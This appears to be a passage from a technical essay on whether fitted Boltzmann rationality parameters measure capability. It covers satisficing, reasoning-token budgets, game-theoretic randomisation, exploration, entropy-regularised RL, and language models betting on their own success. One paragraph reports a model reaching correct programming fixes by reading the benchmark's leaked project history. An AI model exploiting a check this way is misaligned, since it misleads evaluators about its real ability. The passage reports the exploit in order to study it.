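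That correction would be wrong for an agent that stops because searching takes effort. It chooses the 0.85 option only because it hasn't looked at the 0.95 one. An observer could distinguish the two agents by showing each of them both options at once, so that neither has to search. The agent that stopped to save effort would choose 0.95, while the agent whose objective is already fulfilled at 0.85 would still have no preference.

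#### Jumps at the standard

Satisficers ignore many differences in value, but they can respond sharply to small changes. Suppose one option is worth 0.9 and another improves from 0.799 to 0.801, crossing the satisficer's threshold. The satisficer's probability of taking the second option jumps from zero to 50%. For a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 10, it rises only from 26.7% to 27.1%. An exact maximiser doesn't respond at all, because the second option is still worse.

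A satisficer's choices jump when an option crosses its standard, just as an exact maximiser's jump when two options tie. A group of satisficers with the same standard would all react at once, so they could violate the condition under which refitting a published forecast converges. If their standards were spread evenly between 0.7 and 0.9, improving an option by 0.01 within that range would make it acceptable to only another 5% of them, and the group would respond smoothly, like the drivers who differed in their tolerance for traffic.

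### Whether reasoning models stop when thinking stops paying

When a language model reasons before answering, each token takes time and money, so it faces a stopping decision much like the house seller's. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) gives the rule for a single further step:

continue if E[V(next state) − V(current state)] > κ,

where V is the value of the agent's current state of progress and κ is the cost of the step. This is the comparison that determined r, with κ in place of c.

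Some evidence suggests that models adapt their effort to the task. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave versions of DeepSeek and Qwen 3,000 puzzles in which two of up to 16 variables determined an outcome. The models mostly tested one pair at a time when there were few variables, but with more variables they tended to go through the observations and rule out pairs, which is usually faster. They made this switch less often, or hardly at all, for logical rules under which each observation rules out few pairs. Their responses were also longer for larger puzzles.

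Hu and colleagues interpret this as sensible use of limited resources, which emerged even though training did not reward the models for saving computation. They acknowledge that longer reasoning may instead reflect the models' difficulty tracking many possibilities. Larger puzzles also take more steps to solve. A better test is whether a model spends more effort where success is worth more.

#### An exam with one budget

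Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, ran this test. They gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with a single token budget for the whole exam. The models could see how many points each question was worth and could answer in any order. These are the average correlations between the tokens spent on a question and three of its features:

| Questions in the exam | Later position | Greater difficulty | More points |
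|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | +0.33 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −0.38 | +0.26 | +0.04 |
| 20 | −0.48 | +0.11 | +0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in order and ran short of tokens for the later ones. In the longest exams, the five smaller open-weight models did substantial work on only 40% of the questions. When told to plan their budget, the models spread their effort more evenly but didn't put more of it into the questions worth more.

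In the longest exam, larger models reached more of the questions than smaller ones in the same family. For example, Qwen3 reached 34% with 8 billion parameters and 44% with 32 billion. But DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro, the newest models in the study, reached only 23% and 29%. Evidently, being better at solving questions doesn't ensure that a model can judge which ones to work on.

#### Wasted thought and harmful thought

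Researchers disagree about how much excess reasoning hurts performance. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reports that models often reach the right answer, keep reasoning and then abandon it, so stopping at the best moment would bring large gains. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) also found that extra tokens help less as reasoning gets longer and can eventually hurt.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, show how a falling accuracy curve can be misleading. Suppose a model finishes 80 easy problems quickly and gets 95% of them right, then works longer on 20 hard ones and gets 40% right. Accuracy is lower among the long answers, even if the extra thinking improved every one of them. In six models on two sets of mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues traced the declines to this effect. Even stopping at the best possible moment would have added at most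 1.8 percentage points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.5 for one with 7 billion. On written mathematics, then, excess thinking seems more wasteful than harmful. *Thinking Past the Answer* may also be right, because it includes problems with images, which models sometimes reinterpret as they think.

The waste can be large. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that reasoning tokens account for a median of 94.7% of the cost of running a reasoning model. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compares the effort settings of eight models on mathematics, science and programming tasks. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol spent an average of $0.27 per task on these programming tasks at low effort and $1.24 at a very high setting. Sun and colleagues conclude that the setting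 acts more like a fixed multiplier than a budget that the model can leave unspent.

One possible reason is that training doesn't penalise the models for taking more steps. If it rewards only correct answers, κ is zero up to the token limit, and any expected improvement justifies another step. In the search example, c = 0 gives r = 1, so the agent never stops. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* suggests that training may instead favour features of longer responses, whether or not they make the answer more accurate. In either case, persistence could suit the training objective but still be a poor use of the customer's money.

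#### A standard from outside the model

Sun and colleagues also tested a simple form of satisficing. They ran each model at its lowest effort setting, checked the answer and raised the effort only if the answer failed the check. For every model and benchmark, this did at least as well as always using the highest setting, and it cost less for most of the proprietary models. The models couldn't reliably choose the right setting from the task description alone, so the method depended on having a way to check answers.

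A check can also accept solutions its designers didn't intend. The files in the original version of one programming benchmark included the project's history, which sometimes contained the correct fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at very high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at very high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

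## Hedging, exploring and randomising on purpose

A satisficer passes over the best option because a good enough one will do. An agent that wants the best result it can get may also pass over the option an observer ranks highest, or choose differently each time it faces the same menu, because it is trying to outguess an opponent, learn something or avoid a risk. An observer who fits β to its choices will treat all of this as noise. The claim about capability depends on whether the reasons for such behaviour fade as the agent improves.

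### Opponents who can predict a choice

Suppose two people play matching pennies for a penny a round, and the one who wants a match shows heads 60% of the time. An opponent who notices can always show tails and win 0.2 pennies a round on average. The first player can avoid being exploited only by showing heads half the time.

McKelvey and Palfrey's quantal response equilibrium applies the Boltzmann formula to such games. Each player chooses according to the formula, with λ in place of β, and values each option by its expected payoff against the other players' actual choice probabilities. An equilibrium is a set of probabilities that meets this condition for every player at once.

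In ordinary matching pennies, each player shows heads half the time in equilibrium, whatever λ is. When one player does this, the other's two options have the same expected value, so the formula gives them equal probability. Someone who picks at random out of ignorance therefore shows heads as often as someone who has worked out the best strategy, and an observer can't tell from these frequencies which of them has the higher λ.

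In the lopsided version that McKelvey and Palfrey analysed, the player who wants a match earns four times as much for matching on the first option as on the second. *Doing statistical game theory* computes its equilibria, with payoffs in US cents:

| λ | Player who wants a match takes the first option | Opponent takes the first option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 61% | 41% |
| 3.3 | 61% | 30% |
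| infinite | 50% | 20% |

The player who wants a match chooses each option half the time at both extremes of λ. At λ = 0 the player ignores the payoffs, and at infinite λ the opponent has adjusted until the two options are equally good.

Play also stays random when λ is large but finite. The logarithm of the odds equals λ times the gap in value, so for the opponent to favour the second option by 4 to 1, this product must be ln 4, about 1.39. As λ rises, the gap shrinks in inverse proportion, to about 0.014 cents at λ = 100, and the odds stay close to 4 to 1. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that as the noise vanishes, these equilibria approach Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If a game's only Nash equilibrium is random, the limit is random too, so a low temperature doesn't imply predictable behaviour.

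#### Two estimates from the same choices

A fit can go badly wrong, as it did for the last four rounds of the experiment on this game. The players who wanted a match took the first option 45.5% of the time, and their opponents took it 28.5% of the time. The equilibrium method, which finds the equilibrium that best fits these figures, gave the practically infinite λ mentioned earlier.

*Doing statistical game theory* also tried a quicker method, which calculates each option's value from how often opponents actually chose each of theirs. For the players who wanted a match, the first option was worth about 0.32 cents and the second 0.20, yet they chose the second slightly more often. Their opponents also favoured their lower-paying option. The quicker method therefore gave a λ of 0, meaning completely random choice, although the other method had treated the same choices as perfectly precise.

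Short records also make estimates of λ imprecise. In 100 simulations of 50 rounds each, with a true λ of 1.5, the equilibrium method's estimates ranged from 0 to 5.2.

A good fit is not strong evidence either, unless the modeller restricts the noise. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that without further assumptions the general model can reproduce any behaviour in any game of this kind. The Boltzmann version makes testable predictions, and some fail. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) re-examines an experiment in which people split almost evenly in ordinary matching pennies but were far from the Nash frequencies in two lopsided versions. With a single λ, the model failed to reproduce a large shift in one player's choices between the lopsided games. So the even split in the ordinary game probably doesn't show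 that people had worked out the equilibrium.

More capability removes the need to randomise only when it gives one player an advantage over the other. A player who can predict a weaker opponent's next move should always play the best response to it. Two equally capable players still have reason to randomise, however strong both become.

### Trying options to learn about them

Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a value for each option from its current beliefs and takes the highest, produces randomness that fades with experience. Suppose the agent's beliefs about two options are bell curves with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. The difference between the two draws then follows a bell curve as well, and the chance of taking the option with the higher average is

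Φ(gap / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where the gap is the difference between the two averages. For a gap of 0.1 and equal uncertainty about both options, this gives:

| σ for each option | Observations of each option | Takes the better option | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 64% | 5.7 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 76% | 12 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 92% | 25 |
| 0.02 | 2,500 | over 99.9% | 85 |

The second column assumes that individual payoffs have a standard deviation of 1. The agent follows the same rule in every row, so β rises fifteenfold only because the agent has seen more data.

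A more capable agent may learn more from each observation and so stop exploring sooner on a given task. But it will also tend to take on less familiar tasks, where its uncertainty starts high again. If the values of the options keep changing, its uncertainty never disappears.

#### Exploring without randomness

An agent that can plan its experiments doesn't need to randomise. Suppose one machine always pays 0.5, while another pays either 0.8 or nothing every time, with even odds as to which. The untried machine is worth 0.4 on average. With one round left, the agent should take the sure 0.5. With six rounds left, it should try the other machine once and stay if it pays. This earns

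½ × (6 × 0.8) + ½ × (5 × 0.5) = 3.65

on average, compared with 3.0 for always taking the sure payment. An observer who considers only the average payoff of each choice will see this agent take the worse machine at the start of every six-round game. No positive β explains that, even though the agent is following the best plan.

Wang and Wilson (2026) note in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* that calculating the best plan is impractical in most realistic problems, and that a little randomness can perform almost as well. A more capable agent may therefore replace random exploration with planned exploration, but both lower the fitted β.

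Wang and Wilson studied exploration by having 65 people play games with two slot machines. Each game began with four instructed plays, followed by either one or six free choices. On the first free choice, people took the machine with the lower average payout more often when they had six choices than when they had one. With six choices, they were also more likely to take the machine they knew less about, which suggests some planning.

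To find out how much of the variability was random, Wang and Wilson showed each participant every game twice, several minutes apart, without telling them. Suppose someone takes the lower-paying machine 20% of the time. Their two answers will differ in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of pairs if these choices are random, and never if they are a fixed response to the payouts on display. The actual rate fell in between. Wang and Wilson estimated that at least 14% of the apparent noise was a consistent response to what people saw, and at most 86% was random. Both parts grew when participants had more choices left to make.

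#### More careful learning and more variable choice

*Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* (Lee, Rouault and Wyart, 2023) separated noise in people's choices from noise in their learning. Participants chose between two options whose average payoffs either stayed fixed for a short round or drifted over a long one. The model had a temperature for the choices and a separate parameter for errors in updating the estimated values.

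When the payoffs drifted, people's choice temperature rose and their learning became more precise. Both effects appeared in a sample of 154 people and again in a second sample of 142. Because the same people played both versions, lower ability can't explain the higher temperature. Lee and colleagues' simulations suggest that both changes are useful when an option that used to be worse may now be better.

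This doesn't make variable choice a sign of skill. Participants with higher temperatures were less accurate (rank correlation −0.38). Lee and colleagues also simulated an ideal learner that always took the option with the highest estimated value, and it outperformed people in every condition. In this task, at least, better estimates would have improved people's performance more than extra exploration.

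Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Noise in Cognition*, argue that much of the variability in human judgement is useful. They propose that the mind works through uncertain problems by sampling possible answers, which helps it find alternatives it would otherwise miss. They point out that people reverse about a quarter of their choices between gambles of similar average value, but only 2% to 5% when one gamble is at least as good as the other in every respect. Someone who valued money slightly differently on each occasion would show this pattern, because every way of valuing money favours the better gamble. The comparison is imperfect because the better gamble also has a higher average payoff. If the sampling proposal is right, an agent that could draw more samples before acting would behave less variably.

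### Hidden facts and short memories

When an agent can see everything relevant about its situation, there is always a deterministic policy that does as well as any random one. But a random policy can do strictly better than every deterministic one when something important is hidden and the agent responds only to what it currently sees, according to a 1994 result by Satinder Singh and colleagues that Pitis cites.

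Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, give the example of a cookie in one of two jars. An agent that always looks in the same jar may never find it. Suppose the agent thinks the cookie is in the left jar with probability 80%, and looks again and again without remembering where it has looked. If p(j) is the probability that the cookie is in jar j, and π(j) is how often the agent looks there, the expected number of looks is

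Σ p(j)/π(j).

Eysenbach and Levine show that the best policy makes π(j) proportional to the square root of p(j). Here that means looking in the left jar two-thirds of the time, which takes 1.8 looks on average. Matching the probabilities, with 80% of looks in the left jar, takes 2 on average, as does looking in each jar half the time.

If the agent can remember one look, it should try the left jar first and then the right. This takes only 1.2 looks on average and involves no randomness. Eysenbach and Levine also apply their model to a doctor who tries one treatment after another, but a doctor who keeps records has no reason to randomly prescribe a drug that has already failed.

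In this case the standard claim holds. If the observer values each jar by its chance of containing the cookie, the forgetful agent has a β of about 1.2, while the first look by the agent with a memory gives an infinite β. An observer who doesn't know that the left jar was empty can still misinterpret the second look, because the agent appears to choose the less likely jar.

#### Mice that learned to be unpredictable

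In *Mice adaptively generate choice variability in a deterministic task*, Belkaid, Bousseyrol and colleagues (2020) found a similar role for memory. Their mice moved between three locations and could not earn two rewards in a row at the same one, so each move was a choice between two targets. After training, most mice ran in circles. The researchers then changed the rule to reward whichever move made the last ten choices less repetitive. Running in circles now earned no reward, random moves earned one about 75% of the time, and a mouse that memorised a suitable sequence could earn one every time.

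The mice became more variable over successive sessions, and their success rate levelled off near 75%. Belkaid and colleagues modelled them as learners that chose by the Boltzmann formula and remembered a certain number of past moves. Raising the temperature increased the success rate of simulated mice that remembered up to three moves, but reduced it for those that remembered four or more. The model best fit the real mice with a memory of three moves and a temperature that rose with practice.

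These mice also kept varying their path when the researchers switched to giving rewards on a random 75% of moves, although they no longer had anything to gain from it. Mice that went straight from training to the random rewards mostly kept circling. The two groups would have had different fitted temperatures in the same task because of what they had done before.

#### Students and rats

More capable agents don't always vary their choices less. Eysenbach and Levine cite a comparison in which Yale students nearly always matched probabilities, while rats almost always chose the better option. They also cite evidence that adults and older children match probabilities more often than young children do.

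Suppose the left option gives a reward on 70% of trials and the right option on the other 30%, in random order. An animal that always goes left gets a reward 70% of the time. A student who goes left on 70% of trials gets a reward only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The student's β is about 2.1 and the animal's is infinite.

Researchers still disagree about why people do this. The students may have been looking for a pattern, which would have let them win every time if there had been one. If so, their ability to recognise patterns made them do worse on a task that had none. A general strength can therefore raise the effective temperature on some tasks.

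### Guarding against the worst case

An agent may also vary its choices because the conditions it meets later could differ from those in training. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its reward plus a bonus for policy entropy. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that this bonus protects the agent against certain changes in the rewards.

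For a single choice among n options, we can write their result as a game. An adversary looks at the agent's choice probabilities and then lowers the reward of each option a by d(a), within the limit

Σ exp(d(a)) ≤ n.

A negative d(a) raises the reward for a, so the adversary has to make some options better to make others worse. The most it can take from the agent on average is ln n − H, where H is the policy entropy. The agent's worst-case reward is therefore its average reward plus H, minus the constant ln n, so maximising reward plus entropy also maximises the worst-case reward.

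Eysenbach and Levine's simplest example has two options worth 2 and 1:

| Policy | Average reward | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the better option | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| Take each half the time | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Boltzmann formula with β = 1 | 1.73 | 1.62 |

The Boltzmann policy has the best worst case of any policy. The value β = 1 comes from the limit on the adversary. If we replace exp(d(a)) with exp(βd(a)), the best policy has coefficient β, and a lower β corresponds to an adversary that can do more damage. Here a fitted β would measure how large a disturbance the agent is prepared for, not how well it chooses.

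Eysenbach and Levine also give a weaker guarantee for changes in how the world responds to the agent's actions. It provides only a lower bound on performance, and the agent has to train on a more pessimistic reward than the one its designer cares about. The range of changes it covers is at least as large as the policy's entropy.

In one of their experiments, a simulated robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then put a barrier in the way. An arm trained only for reward always used the same route and almost always hit the barrier. The arm trained with the entropy bonus had learned many routes and often got past. In another task, the robot had to put a peg into a hole, and the researchers moved the hole in whichever direction was worst for the robot. Both robots coped with small shifts, but only the one trained with the bonus coped with shifts of 1.5 to 2 centimetres.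 Neither coped with larger shifts.

In a navigation task, the extra variety appeared only after the agent had moved precisely past an area that carried a large penalty. A single β fitted to the whole journey would not describe either part well.

A robot that can see the barrier and plan a new route doesn't need to choose its route at random. Greater capability removes this reason for randomness only when the agent can detect a change in time to respond. Eysenbach and Levine found that randomising protects against changes only when the entropy bonus is fairly large, and they don't present it as the ideal way to make an agent robust.

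### Choosing a safe middle option

Hedging need not involve any randomness. Suppose a travel agent has to book a holiday for a client who can't be reached. The client probably wants adventure, with a probability of 70%, but may want quiet:

| Holiday | Value if the client wants adventure | Value if the client wants quiet | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain trek | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Lakeside town | 6 | 6 | 6 |
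| Beach resort | 0 | 10 | 3 |

A risk-averse travel agent may choose the town every time. For instance, if satisfaction grows with the square root of value, the trek scores 0.7 × √10 ≈ 2.2 and the town scores √6 ≈ 2.4.

An observer who assumes that only expected value counts will see the agent choose the second-best option, the town, every time. The best-fitting β is about 0.27, at which the model predicts the trek 48% of the time, the town 36% and the beach 16%. The model therefore represents a completely consistent agent as noisy, and gives some probability to the beach, which the agent would never book.

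Repeating the choice would expose the mistake, because with β = 0.27 the chance of ten bookings in a row for the town is about 1 in 25,000. Raising the stakes would also expose it, as with the two-step planner, because the cautious agent would still book the town.

Even an agent that cares only about expected value will choose the town if it is unsure enough of the client's objective. If it assigns a 55% probability to the client wanting adventure, the expected values are 5.5 for the trek, 6 for the town and 4.5 for the beach. An observer who is certain that the client wants adventure will value the three at 10, 6 and 0, and will estimate β at only 0.04 from the agent's choice.

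If greater capability helps the agent find out what the client wants, it removes the second kind of hedging. It also weakens the first kind, since the cautious agent switches to the trek once it is more than 77% sure. The agent may still be averse to risk, because that aversion is part of what it values. An agent that can't resolve its uncertainty has reason to keep hedging, however good it is at everything else.

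#### Language models that bet on their own success

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested how models make risky choices that depend on their own ability. They offered each model a series of nine programming contracts. Each contract paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for a wrong one. The model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. The researchers selected the tasks so that each model could solve half of them.

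Every model was overconfident, but its decisions followed its stated odds closely. For nearly all contracts, a simple cutoff in those odds predicted whether the model would accept. The cutoffs implied risk aversion. For example, a model with no profit so far that accepts only above 70% must weigh losing a dollar about 2.3 times as heavily as gaining one.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models choose approximately rationally given their own estimates. The cutoffs are the main evidence. The researchers also report that each model's inferred utility rises with its profit, but their method guarantees this for any cutoff between 0 and 100%. The models also wrote the odds and then the decision in the same reply, which may have made the two agree more than they otherwise would.

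The result is quite different for an observer who knows which tasks a model can solve. Suppose a model accepts 90% of the contracts it can fulfil and 70% of those it can't. If it makes the right decision 60% of the time, with a dollar at stake each time, its fitted β is about 0.41 per dollar. Yet the model may follow its own cutoff without exception. Its errors would then come from inaccurate knowledge of its abilities, which a higher β wouldn't correct.

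More capable models weren't reliably better at predicting their own success either. On 1,140 programming tasks, the more capable Claude models were better at predicting which ones they could solve, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend. The models had to state their odds without reasoning first, because they could otherwise have solved the task before predicting. On longer software tasks, where reasoning was allowed, the reasoning models predicted their success no better than the others.

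Some models learned to make better decisions during the nine contracts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 came to accept only about half of them, and its profits rose, although its stated odds fell much less than its acceptance rate. These refusals look like errors to an observer who trusts the stated odds and counts only expected dollars. A contract that seems to be worth 30 cents at the stated odds of 65% is worth nothing at the true rate of 50%.

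Barkan and colleagues attribute the refusals to risk aversion. The model may instead have learned from its failures to discount its stated odds. Risk aversion could persist in a more capable model, but the discounting should fade once the stated odds become accurate.
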